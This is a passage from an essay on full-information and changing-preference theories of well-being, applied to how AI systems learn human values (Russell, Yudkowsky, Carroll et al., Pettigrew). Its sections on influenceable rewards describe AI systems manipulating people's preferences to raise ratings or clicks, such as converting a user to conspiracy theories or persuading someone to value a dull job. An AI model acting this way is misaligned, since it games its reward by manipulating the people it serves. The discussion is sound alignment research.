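In *Facts and Values*, Railton (1986) turned the informed self into an adviser. Suppose a person, A, becomes A+ when given complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination. We then ask A+ what she would want A to want, since what A+ wants for herself may be irrelevant. For example, the fully informed graduate does not want to visit the orchestra to find out what it is like, because she already knows, but she may well want her uninformed self to visit.

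*An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) retells Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk. An informed Lonnie would know that clear liquids would help and milk would not, so he would want the ill Lonnie to want clear liquids. If Lonnie happens to drink some and feels better, he may gradually come to want them whenever he has the same symptoms. Railton takes this as a sign that a person's good is a real fact about him, which he can discover by trial and error.

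Loeb rejects all these theories but describes their attraction well. They tie a person's good to her own motives, which explains why she should take an interest in it. If her good were unrelated to anything she could want, she might reasonably ignore it.

### Parfit's addictive drug

A theory based on a person's desires also has to specify which desires count. A *summative* theory counts all her desires about her own life. It adds points for each desire she fulfils and subtracts points for each one she doesn't, with more points for stronger desires. A *global* theory counts only her preferences about her whole life, or about some part of it considered as a whole.

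Parfit tests the two with an imagined offer. He will inject you with an addictive drug, and every morning from then on you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the injection nor the desire is pleasant or painful, but the desire becomes painful if it goes unfulfilled for an hour. He will give you all the drug you need, and you will otherwise live as you do now.

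Most people would turn down Parfit's offer, and if he injected them anyway, they would go on wishing that he hadn't. But suppose each morning's desire has a strength of 20 and the wish not to be an addict has a strength of 5. The addict then gains 20 − 5 = 15 points a day, so the summative theory implies that Parfit has done her a favour. The global theory doesn't count the morning desires, because she already took them into account when she decided that she doesn't want to be an addict.

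Parfit argues against trying to save the summative theory by ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. Someone in great pain intensely wants the pain to stop, and would prefer not to have that desire. The revised theory would ignore this desire, and would therefore imply that great pain cannot be bad for anyone.

The example matters for machines that learn preferences because a machine that measured its success by how many strong desires it fulfilled would have a reason to create desires it could easily fulfil. A machine that learned preferences between whole lives would learn that people don't want this done to them.

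Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, disputes the example. Parfit himself holds that an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while she is having it, so the injections must be pleasant. The drug is then much like a morning coffee that someone craves and always gets, and calling it an addiction makes us assume that something is wrong. This is a good objection if the question is what benefits her, but it matters less to Russell, because a person who has watched both films and still wants to stay off the drug prefers the life without it, even if Heathwood is right that she would be missing out.

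Heathwood also finds the definition of a global preference unclear, because each morning's injection is a part of life that the addict can consider as a whole. The films avoid this problem because the viewer compares only complete lives.

### Fifty fine years or an endless drab life

Parfit's other test is a choice between fifty years of extremely high quality and an unlimited number of years that are barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If the drab life is long enough, it contains more fulfilled desires, so it is better according to the summative theory. Parfit doesn't believe this, and expects he would prefer the fifty years whichever life he was leading.

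Heathwood answers with a chain of lives. The first is the fifty years, and the second is a hundred years that are 95% as good at every moment. Nearly everyone would take the hundred. The third is two hundred years that are 95% as good again, and so on. Each life contains 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 times as much good as the one before, but after 90 steps the quality at each moment has fallen to about 1% of where it began. Anyone who prefers each life to the one before it must, if her preferences are transitive, prefer the last life to the first. If she still prefers the fifty years, her preferences are circular, and a global theory doesn't determine what is best for her.

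The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart had accepted a similar conclusion in 1927. According to Heathwood, McTaggart thought it seems wrong because people cannot properly imagine enormously long periods. The experiments on invented lives support him to some extent, because doubling the length of Jen's life made no difference to people's ratings. After 90 doublings, a life lasts about 6 × 10²⁸ years, and no film could give a viewer a sense of such a length. The viewer's choice of the fifty years would therefore be poor evidence about how she values length. But a machine could still learn from her about lives of ordinary length, which are the ones it has to help with.

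### The facts have to be presented somehow

Brandt's procedure requires a person to picture the facts vividly. Velleman objects that she can represent the same facts in different ways, and that these can lead her to want different things. If so, there is no single answer to what she would want with the facts vividly in mind. The answer depends, for example, on whether she reads the facts or sees them, and from whose point of view.

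Russell's films have the same problem. A ten-hour film of sixty years has ten minutes for each year. For the third year in the orchestra, the editor can show the graduate ten minutes of a slow movement that goes perfectly or ten minutes on a coach with a sore shoulder, both of which happened. A scene showing the whole orchestra will also affect her differently from one filmed from her own chair. Removing anything false from the film doesn't settle which version to show her.

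We could count only the choices the judge would make under every reasonable presentation of the lives, including every order of the films. This works for catastrophes, since no honest edit makes a human battery farm attractive, but it probably leaves many pairs of decent careers unranked.

The alternative is to leave the films unedited. Russell describes them as detailed enough to amount to a virtual experience, which could mean that the viewer lives through every hour from the inside. This removes the worry about an editor, but she has to experience two lives this way and still be able to compare them.

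### One mind and two lives

Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable. Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, reconstructs Sobel's argument as a series of choices about how the judge gets her information.

If the judge learned about the lives from very good descriptions instead of living them, she would miss the information that a person can get only by having certain experiences.

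The judge might live the lives one after another and remember each. Suppose the graduate lives the law life to the end and then starts the music life. She arrives at her first rehearsal at twenty-five with an old woman's memories of a whole life in law. Those memories would change how the rehearsal feels, so she wouldn't learn what the music life would be like without them. If she lives exactly as she would have without the memories, it is hard to see how she can still have them.

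The last possibility is amnesia. She forgets the law life before she begins the music life, so that both are genuine, and gets all her memories back at the end. But the lawyer and the musician she became, having each lived a full life, may disagree about which life was better, and it isn't clear whose opinion the woman with both sets of memories should adopt.

Combining the opinions is hard. Suppose the musician gives music 9 and law 5, and the lawyer gives music 7 and law 8. The totals are 16 for music and 13 for law. But if one of the cautious lawyer's points means as much as five of the musician's, the lawyer's 1-point preference for law outweighs the musician's 4-point preference for music. We need a common scale before we can add the scores, and neither woman can provide one.

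Sobel also doubts that a judge without human limits would value things as we do. Murphy (1999) quotes his claim that the limits a full-information theory removes help shape our capacity to value anything. The graduate cares about the seat partly because she has one life and may never get another offer. A judge who has lived ten thousand careers might feel nothing about it. The judge might even find the graduate's life so pathetic that she would wish the graduate dead. Sobel raises this possibility, and Gwern dismisses it as treating an idealised system too much like a person.

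Gwern's main reply is that the argument requires a judge who never makes a mistake. To show what is wrong with it, he gives a stronger version in which lives are treated as computer programs. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given interesting property, so no judge could get every life right. But the same reasoning would defeat any moral theory that has to deal with programs, even one that only forbids setting off bombs, so it proves too much. A judge who may sometimes be wrong can manage with incomplete information.

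This is a good reply for anyone building a machine, since the machine will make mistakes anyway. It is a weaker defence of the theory, because the judge can be mistaken only if there is a right answer independent of her verdict. Under a full-information theory, her verdict is what makes the answer right. If the lawyer and the musician disagree, the theory provides no further fact to settle which of them is right.

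One of Gwern's readers suggests a better solution. If some fully informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable for her. A definition of a person's good can be acceptable even if it leaves some comparisons between lives undecided, just as a definition of baldness can be acceptable even if it leaves some heads undecided. On this view, Sobel has found gaps in the ranking, much like the ones that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect.

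Gwern also describes a reply by Anton Tupa, who denies that the judge has to adopt the viewpoint of each life. Tupa finds it hard to see how knowing what something is like could be evaluative in any important sense. Someone who knows all the other facts about a life could therefore assess it from outside.

Russell's viewer can take either position, but each has a drawback. If she only watches, she keeps her own point of view, so she avoids the disagreement between the lawyer and the musician, but she may not learn what it is like to be a woman who has stopped missing music. If the films give her the full experience of both lives, she does learn this, but Sobel's questions about order, memory and conflicting verdicts then apply to her as to any other judge.

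### Whether the judge still has authority over you

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, asks why anyone should care what her fully informed self wants. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, illustrates the problem using the example of a woman who freely tells her friends about their faults. Her ideal adviser needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them. But the woman herself may have no empathy, in which case she may not care what the adviser wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to order chocolate pie.

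Rosati then questions whether the adviser could exist. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream is easy because neither changes your tastes. But choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of bluntness means choosing which sensibilities to develop, and you need the right ones to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference.

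Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, and he points out that her arguments apply only to full information. A theory could instead be based on what a person would want if she knew everything she herself was capable of knowing. The blunt woman's adviser would then be no more sensitive than the woman could become.

Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals about what kind of person to be are already among her motives. If the blunt woman wishes she were kinder, she has a reason of her own to listen to a kinder adviser. This answer is convincing for people who have such a wish, but it gives no such reason to a woman who is happy to be blunt.

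Rosati's complaint assumes that nothing can be good for a person unless she is capable of caring about it. Sarch (2010) rejects this assumption. He examines five of Rosati's arguments for it and concludes that none succeeds. If he is right, the adviser may be correct about the blunt woman's good even though she will never care about it. But defending a full-information theory this way weakens the link between a person's good and her motives, which made the theory attractive.

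Zhuang's example shows how the link can fail. David, miserable in a foreign country, is about to turn on the radio, unaware of a music festival near his flat. A fully informed David might love music and want the actual David to go. But if the actual David has no feeling for music, it seems odd to say that an evening he won't enjoy is good for him because somebody he might have become would enjoy it.

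A comment on Gwern's essay quotes a 2005 objection by David Enoch. We have a reason to keep a watch in good order because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery would do no harm. Similarly, if a person's wishes are what make a life good for her, there seems to be no reason to correct them with more information. The most plausible answer is that her wishes are about the lives themselves. If she wants the orchestra because she imagines champagne and encores, she partly wants a life that isn't on offer. This justifies telling her about the coach and the hotels, but not giving her every fact and the mind of a chameleon.

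Russell asks what you would prefer "based on who you are now", which avoids much of Rosati's objection. The viewer has the graduate's character and tastes, so the graduate has an obvious reason to care what the viewer picks. But the viewer stays like the graduate only if the films don't affect her too much, and going through sixty years of concerts, quarrels and bereavements in an afternoon may make her a different person.

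Russell therefore faces a trade-off. A brief film leaves the graduate's character alone but gives the editor a great deal of power. A complete virtual life leaves nothing out, but its viewer may be nearly as foreign to the graduate as Railton's A+. The best version is probably in between, detailed enough that a little more wouldn't change her mind but not so detailed that it turns her into someone else. Russell seems to expect that such a point exists, since he remarks that a clear preference would often emerge long before the films were complete. It surely does for a choice between the orchestra and prison. For the orchestra and law, her preference might not settle before the films had changed her character.

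### Experiences nobody can value in advance

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that the problem arises before anyone tries to compare two lives. Some experiences are *epistemically transformative*, meaning they teach you something you could not have learned without having them. Some are also *personally transformative*, because they change what you care about most. Paul's examples of experiences that do both include having a child and, hypothetically, becoming a vampire. If you cannot know what being a vampire would be like for you, you cannot assign it a value in an expected utility calculation.

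An obvious reply is to ask the vampires. If nearly all of them are delighted, that is evidence that you would be too. Paul answers that other people's reports don't tell you how it would be for you in particular, and that if you let their average decide, you are no longer choosing from your own point of view. She suggests asking yourself instead whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become.

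Paul, like Russell, uses the durian as an example. Tasting one teaches you something new without otherwise changing you, so a short virtual experience would solve the problem completely. Russell's films give the viewer the missing experience by stipulation, so Paul's point about knowledge doesn't apply to them, but her point about personal change still does. The same footage that shows the graduate what motherhood is like may also give her a mother's priorities. Whether her old or new priorities should then count is a separate question about changing preferences.

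Paul's argument concerns what someone can know about her own future from the inside. A machine might predict from other evidence which film she would pick, as Russell's robot could with Harriet and the durian. But Paul would object if the graduate joined the orchestra because a machine told her she would like it, even if the prediction were accurate. She would be handing over the decision, much as if she had followed the average vampire.

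### Extrapolated volition and the last judge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed a version for all of humanity in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He argued that a superintelligent AI should act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It should rely on this extrapolation only where people's wishes converge. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid making today's moral mistakes permanent and to stop a small group of programmers from imposing their values on everyone else.

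Full-information theories define what is good for one person. Yudkowsky instead wanted a procedure for deciding what a powerful machine should do, and he left the extrapolated people to work out what is good. His procedure partly answers Sobel because it doesn't require one mind to remember every possible life. It also offers Rosati a partial answer, because people who become more like the people they wished they were have changed in a direction they already approved of. This is close to Beaulieu's point about ideals.

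But those ideals can conflict. The graduate wishes she were braver and also a more dutiful daughter. If the machine extrapolates the first wish, she joins the orchestra, and if it extrapolates the second, she joins the firm. Somebody has to decide which wish to extrapolate first and how far. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that the proposal leaves many such choices open, including whose wishes to extrapolate, and for example whether to count embryos or people with severe dementia.

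As a safeguard, Yudkowsky considered a *last judge*, an ordinary person who would inspect the outcome, and could veto it, before the machine brought it about. Her preferences are not extrapolated, so she is much closer to Russell's viewer than to Railton's A+. She only has to recognise a terrible future, as in Russell's weaker claim about catastrophes.

Rosati's objection has little force against the last judge, who is an actual human with human concerns, but Velleman's has a lot, because somebody has to prepare what she sees. If the machine prepares it, it also chooses the perspective from which she sees it. She might approve Russell's cruise ship because the passengers look comfortable, or veto a good future because it looks strange to someone from the present. Giving her more information would make both mistakes less likely, but it would also make her less like the ordinary person whose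 judgment the safeguard relies on.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explores this tension in "On the Limits of Idealized Values" (2021). He is drawn to the idea that he should value what an idealised version of himself would value. He imagines, among others, a ghostly copy of himself that can explore the world freely and think for as long as it likes, and "galaxy Joe", an enhanced self so vast and alien that the actual Joe can no longer follow its reasons. He asks whether he should defer to galaxy Joe if it wanted something that seemed to him pointless or horrible.

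Carlsmith answers that a person can be idealised in many ways, that these may lead to different values, and that there may be no fact about which way is right. He can use idealised selves as advisers and ask how each came to its view, but at some point he has to decide for himself which to trust. This seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who hoped a machine could find a person's values simply by calculating what she would think after ideal reflection, because the designer's choice of method may also determine the result.

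### Asking people how they want to reflect

In an online discussion of value learning, one participant worried that if different experiences turn someone into a different person with different values, she may have no true utility function for a machine to learn. Another replied that the machine could proceed in two stages, which would let the person choose the method herself.

The machine would first learn only how the person, as she is now, wants her life to go while she works out what she values. She might want a safe and supportive place to think, other people to talk to, and some help from the AI, but no powerful system trying to push her in any direction. The machine would then predict a range of future lives that fit this description and learn her full utility function only from what she does in those lives.

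The graduate, for instance, might ask for a year with her rent paid, honest friends and no deadline from the orchestra. The assistant would learn from what she would do after such a year and ignore what she did on the night of the offer, with her parents in the next room. She would have changed by then, but in circumstances she had chosen for the purpose. This approach meets Rosati's objection better than A+ does, and it doesn't require anyone to live two whole lives and compare them.

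The critic replied that the proposal still depends on an assumption about how people make mistakes. It treats everything a person does as possibly mistaken, except what she says about how she wants her life to go. The critic thought this assumption was better than most of its kind but could still be wrong. For example, people say they want autonomy and freedom from manipulation, but they might be better off letting the AI argue with them about their values.

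The proposer largely agreed. He said he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go, and that he wanted protection from the AI's arguments only because he didn't know how to listen to them safely. The critic granted that a machine following the proposal might come close enough to a person's real values to produce a great future.

How close it comes depends heavily on the first stage. If the graduate asks to spend her year of reflection at a conservatory, most of the future versions of her that the machine predicts will probably want to be musicians, and if she asks to spend it at her parents' house, more of them may want to be lawyers. The machine would need to check whether it reaches the same conclusion wherever she spends the year. If it does, she has good reason to trust the conclusion. Otherwise, the machine should tell her that the conclusion depends on the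 place before she chooses one.

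## Lives that change what the person wants

If a year at a conservatory could make the graduate want to be a musician, a decade in an orchestra or a law firm could change what she wants much more. She would then judge her life by preferences it had helped to produce.

Russell distinguishes two ways someone's preferences can seem to change. A *preference update* is learning more about what one already prefers. Someone who tries durian and loves it has the same palate as before but now knows more about it. A *preference change* is coming to prefer something different for a reason other than learning more about one's earlier preferences. For example, a man who hates durian might eat it every week to please his in-laws until he no longer minds it.

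An update is fairly easy to handle, because the later preference is better evidence of what the person wants. After a real change there are two sets of preferences, and neither is a more accurate version of the other. Russell worries about whether to follow the preferences a person has when she makes a choice or those she will have while living with the results. He also worries that machines will inevitably alter people's preferences. A robot that does all the cooking will probably affect how its owner feels about cooking, whatever its designers intended.

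### The life its owner will rate highest

Today the graduate rates the music life 8 and the law life 6. After a decade of law she would rate the law life 9, and after a decade of music she would rate the music life 7. Suppose that each career would also lower her opinion of the other:

| Who is rating | Law life | Music life |
|---|---|---|
| The graduate today | 6 | 8 |
| The graduate after a decade of law | 9 | 4 |
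| The graduate after a decade of music | 5 | 7 |

A woman is choosing between joining an orchestra and joining a law firm. She now rates the musician's life 8 and the lawyer's 6, so a machine that follows her present ranking helps her join the orchestra. But she would rate her life 7 if she became a musician and 9 if she became a lawyer, so a machine that picks the life she will rate highest once she is living it steers her to the firm.

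The second rule has some merit, because the lawyer knows what practising law is like. Perhaps the graduate would discover that contract disputes are more absorbing than she had imagined. The rise from 6 to 9 would then be an update, and today's 6 would be a mistake. But the same rise could come from spending ten years among colleagues who think music is a hobby, and a machine can't distinguish the two cases from the ratings alone. Russell's films could help separate them. If the graduate watched the law film and raised her rating to 9 without otherwise changing, the rise would be an update. If she still gave the law life a 6, the other three points would come from how practising law changes her.

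The rule also lets a machine succeed without improving her life, because it can raise the final rating by making her easier to please. Suppose she would now rate a dull clerical job 3, but a few months of skilful persuasion could convince her that ambition is vanity and that she needs only a quiet room and a steady income. She would then rate the job 10. The rule ranks this outcome above both law and music, although the job is as dull as before. This can happen without any designer intending it, because training that rewards high final ratings reinforces whatever raises them, and a person's standards may be easier to change than her circumstances.

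Russell thinks this already happens on social media, where algorithms choose posts to maximise the chance of a click. An algorithm can get clicks by showing users what they like, but it can get more by making their tastes more predictable. He suggests that people with extreme political views are more predictable, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, a large claim that he supports with only a few paragraphs. There is better evidence for his premise that platforms influence their users. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite a randomised study in which people gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections. They followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. However, the study doesn't show that an algorithm had learned to make users more predictable.

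### Patients whose preferences shift

Doctors already have to decide which of a patient's preferences to follow. In 1990, Maurice Slevin and colleagues compared newly diagnosed cancer patients with similar people who didn't have cancer. The patients were willing to undergo gruelling chemotherapy for a much smaller chance of benefit. So a healthy woman who writes down that she would refuse such treatment may want it if she gets cancer. But the study compared different people, rather than the same people before and after diagnosis. Some of the gap may also reflect better understanding rather than changed values, because a diagnosis makes it much easier to imagine what is at stake.

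Terri Fried and colleagues (2007) repeatedly asked the same older patients with advanced illness whether they would accept life-sustaining treatment, and many patients' answers went back and forth. A doctor who resolves to follow a patient's later preference may therefore have to choose between conflicting later preferences.

A study by Dylan Smith and colleagues (2006) comes closer to separating a change in what people want from an update in what they know. It compared people living with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag, with people whose colostomies had been reversed. The former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than the current patients did. Both groups had lived with one, so inexperience can't explain the difference. People's preferences may adapt to their present condition, or the former patients may have had bad memories of the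 colostomy. In either case, someone facing the operation can't settle how bad it would be by asking people who have had it, because their answers depend on whether they still have a colostomy.

### The Russian nobleman

Derek Parfit's best-known example of this conflict is a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he knows his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man she married as gone. In middle age he changes his mind and asks her to revoke it.

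Parfit thinks she could reasonably feel bound by her promise. She made it to the young man, and the middle-aged man can't release her from a promise she made to somebody else. On this view, the two are almost different people, so neither has automatic authority over the other.

The example is persuasive partly because we admire the young man's ideals. If a greedy young heir made his wife promise to stop him if he ever became generous, few people would want her to keep the promise, although the two cases have the same structure. We seem to side with the better preferences, whether the man holds them earlier or later in life, which doesn't help a machine that has to decide what to do from the preferences alone.

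### Averaging over past and future selves

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) discusses a modern case like the nobleman's. Fernando's pension scheme offers him an irreversible choice to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities after he retires. He wants to accept, but he knows that by then he will want his children to have the money.

Pettigrew proposes that people choose by a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. The Cardiff University blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves I* compares these selves to a group in which the present self is temporarily in charge. Its decisions affect later selves, so it ought to consider their values, though it may be allowed to give its own somewhat more weight. It may also owe something to earlier selves whose sacrifices put it where it is.

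Leaving out the past, let w be the weight the graduate gives her present self, and give the rest to the self who will live the life in question:

$$\text{Law} = 6w + 9(1 - w) = 9 - 3w$$

$$\text{Music} = 8w + 7(1 - w) = 7 + w$$

The two are equal when w is 0.5. If her present self has more than half the weight, she should choose music, and if it has less, she should choose law. The choice depends on the weights, so we need a reason to pick one set over another.

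One option is to give more weight to future selves that resemble the present one. Suppose the lawyer is so different from the graduate that her rating gets a weight of only 0.3, while the musician's gets 0.5, with the remaining weight in each case going to the graduate's present rating. Law then scores 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.9, and music scores 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 7 = 7.5. This protects the graduate from a machine that would remake her, but it also penalises every life in which she would grow a lot.

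Giving the present self more weight also leads people to make plans they later abandon. Suppose Fernando now values the donation at 10 and the gift to his children at 4, and will value them the other way round when he retires. He always gives his present self a weight of 0.6 and his other self 0.4. Today the donation scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 and the gift scores 6.4, so he would pay a small fee to commit himself to the donation. When he retires, the scores will be reversed, so he would pay another fee to undo the commitment. Pettigrew denies that being exploitable in this way makes a person irrational, but even if he is right, Fernando would not want a financial assistant that paid both fees.

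Averaging the different selves' ratings also requires a common scale, which is as hard to find here as it was for Sobel's fully informed judge. The lawyer may have given a 9 only because lawyers give higher marks.

Preferences over lives raise a further problem, because the graduate's 6 for the law life may already take into account that she would become a contented lawyer. If she has watched that happen on film and still gives the life a 6, averaging that 6 with the lawyer's 9 counts the contentment twice. Pettigrew averages *local* utilities, which measure what a self values at one time, to get a *global* utility that can guide decisions. But a considered ranking of whole lives is already global, and nobody has shown how to extract the local part from it.

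The weighted average does have one advantage over asking which choice a person will be glad of, because it can be used to work out which choice is better overall even when she would regret either one. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh knows that writing her novel would raise her literary standards so much that she would regret writing it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and regret not writing it.

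### A reward function that the machine can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, express these conflicts in the mathematics of reinforcement learning. The five authors include Russell. Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process* replaces the usual fixed reward function with one that depends on a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which the machine's actions can change:

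$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

This is the probability that the world will next be in state s and the person in state of mind θ, given the current state of each and the machine's action a. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same person can evaluate the same step differently in different states of mind.

The variable covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Carroll and colleagues agree that a person's beliefs about the world can change without changing her underlying preferences, but they argue that current methods of learning rewards can't separate the two kinds of change. Their model therefore treats anything that alters a person's evaluations as a change in reward, and doesn't include Russell's distinction.

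Including θ in the state lets a single reward function depend on both the world and the person, but the designer still has to decide which θ to use to evaluate each step. The mathematics doesn't determine this choice, though ordinary rewards with a long enough memory can represent whatever she decides.

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing each day. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and a day without them turns him back. In his natural state, Bob gives 10 to each day of doing nothing and −100 to each day of conspiracies, including days on which he would enjoy them. In his influenced state, he gives −100 to a day of doing nothing and 100 to a day of conspiracies. Over three days, the totals are:

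| What the system does | Natural Bob's total | Influenced Bob's total | Each day judged by Bob as he is that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | −300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Shows conspiracies | −300 | 300 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

Each version of Bob wants the policy that the other rejects. If the system scores each day by Bob's reactions on that day, it should convert him, because his enthusiasm on the second and third days outweighs his horror on the first. Over just two days, leaving him alone would score higher, with a total of 20 compared with 0 for converting him.

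If the natural Bob made his −100 much more negative to reflect how much he hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, the influenced Bob could raise his own numbers to defend his way of life, and the natural Bob could respond in turn. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and note that the escalation would never end.

Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain simplifying conditions, a system that plans far enough ahead will influence people if doing so leads to a higher average reward in the long run than any policy without influence. Planning only two days ahead might protect Bob from this, but short-sighted systems cause other harm. A misleading headline earns a click today but loses the reader's trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next click will keep showing it. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid this problem.

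### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgment should count. Their second example, adapted from Parfit, shows why a machine can't avoid the problem by ignoring everything a person comes to want later. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could persuade him to, and he would hate being a poet once he became one.

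| Definition | Whose judgment counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | It rewards converting Bob |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | It rewards converting Bob even if the system runs for one day |
| Initial reward | The person as they are at the start | It locks in early preferences and keeps Derek writing poetry he hates |
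| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the machine | It still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the machine must leave their preferences to develop as they would have without it | It rules out helpful influence and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | It rewards misleading headlines and prevents planning |
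| Privileged reward | One version of the person, whom the designer selects | The designer may select the wrong one |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | It often leaves only inaction |

Systems that maximise clicks over time come closest to the first definition. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF for chat assistants to the second definition, because a rater judges an answer after reading it, by which time it may have influenced her. They acknowledge that this stretches the idea of preference change. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is an example of a privileged reward.

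The last definition is their own and the most cautious. The machine may follow a policy only if every reachable version of the person considers it at least as good as the machine doing nothing. Of the policies that pass, it must choose one for which no alternative is better for one version of the person without being worse for another. This resembles Pettigrew's later test for a *nudge*, a deliberate attempt to steer someone's choice. His test requires the person to approve of the nudge both before and after. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had required only that she consider herself better off afterwards. A nudge towards the law firm passes Paul and Sunstein's test, because the lawyer gives her life a 9 and the music life a 4, but it fails Pettigrew's, because the graduate prefers music today.

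Requiring everyone's approval prevents the machine from converting Bob, but it would also prevent the assistant from helping the graduate. Her traineeship is waiting, so if the assistant does nothing she will probably become a lawyer. The lawyer she might become prefers law and could veto helping her into the orchestra, even though the graduate and the future musician both want it. Carroll and colleagues work out the best policies for five examples. Under ParetoUD, the best policy is to do nothing in four of the five, and in the other it is to make a man anxious about dehydration so that he drinks more water.

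The paper concludes that all eight definitions either reward undesirable influence in some cases or are too cautious to be practical. The examples are tiny and use invented numbers, so they show that each definition can fail but not how often it would. Assuming that the machine knows exactly how people's preferences will change doesn't weaken this result, because the conflicts remain even with that knowledge.

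Their most troubling example is Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone while an AI personal trainer considers urging her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but exercise would give her energy, and she would then want the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob, and no rule that uses only those numbers can treat them differently. The same problem arises with the greedy heir and the idealistic nobleman. A machine also needs other information, such as whether the change comes from deception or from exercise.

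### Limits on how a machine may change someone

Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice, and they think influence is unavoidable and not inherently bad. They propose limiting how a machine may change people. Their model represents a person's beliefs separately from her preferences, which at least allows for Russell's distinction. It also separates what the machine does from how its designers set up the interaction, so one can trace some of the influence to the design of a screen or a question.

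Within this model, the machine tries to improve the person's well-being subject to *meta-preferences*, or constraints on how it may affect her preferences and beliefs. One requires her short-term wants, goals, identity and values not to conflict too much over time. If D measures the conflict between them at each step, the machine must keep

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_t \leq \varepsilon$$

where γ can discount later conflict and ε is the amount the designers will tolerate. Another requires the person to endorse the whole trajectory when she looks back at the end.

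Neither of these constraints would do much for Bob, because a thorough conversion could leave his wants and values in perfect agreement, and the converted Bob would endorse it. Kanwal and Tran also want changes in values to be based on evidence and free of manipulation, and those requirements would have to protect him. Those requirements might work if the theories are false. The graduate is harder to protect, because a machine could draw her towards the law using only true stories about happy lawyers. Kanwal and Tran offer their proposal as a sketch and don't test it on people.

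Russell had also suggested learning meta-preferences, but about the processes that change people rather than the results. If Harriet wishes she wanted less cake, she already prefers a future with less cake but lacks self-control. A preference about a process can be more informative. Pettigrew's Giang values seriousness and doesn't want to abandon it, but he would like to be slightly more frivolous, and he expects that spending time with his friend Gail would help. An assistant could reasonably suggest dinner with her, but it shouldn't assume that he would accept the same change from a month of targeted videos.

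Learning such preferences also influences people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF (2025)* reports an experiment in which people compared routes for a simulated vehicle. Some answered "Which path do you prefer?" and others "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The extra words significantly shifted their answers, though not in the direction the researchers intended. The experiment tested only what people said about vehicle routes, and the effect may not last. But a machine that asks someone how she wants to change could easily shift her answer in an unforeseen direction.

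Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, including Carroll, see changing preferences as another reason to hold a general-purpose assistant to the ideal of a good assistant, with standards that the people concerned would negotiate. A careers adviser already works under similar standards. She can tell the graduate that ten years at a firm tend to make people value security, and introduce her to lawyers and musicians who will speak frankly. She should not wear the graduate down over several months just to get the high ratings that contented lawyers give. These standards would rule out the worst behaviour without settling whether the graduate or the lawyer is right about a life in law. They would also leave room for some deliberate influence, which Russell thinks people may need. He writes that humanity might have to engineer its own preferences towards autonomy and away from self-indulgence, perhaps with the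 help of superintelligent machines, to avoid becoming passengers on the cruise ship.

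## Comparing clips and conversations to train a reward model

Bob's system and the graduate's assistant are imaginary, but researchers have trained real systems on comparisons of trajectories since the early 2010s. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag used comparisons of whole trajectories, though only in small, simple tasks. The best-known experiment since then used comparisons of fragments that lasted a second or two.

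### Teaching a robot to do a backflip

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train machines on tasks where people could recognise success but couldn't easily write a reward function. Such training can take thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could watch, so they asked people to compare pairs of short clips and fitted a reward model to the answers.

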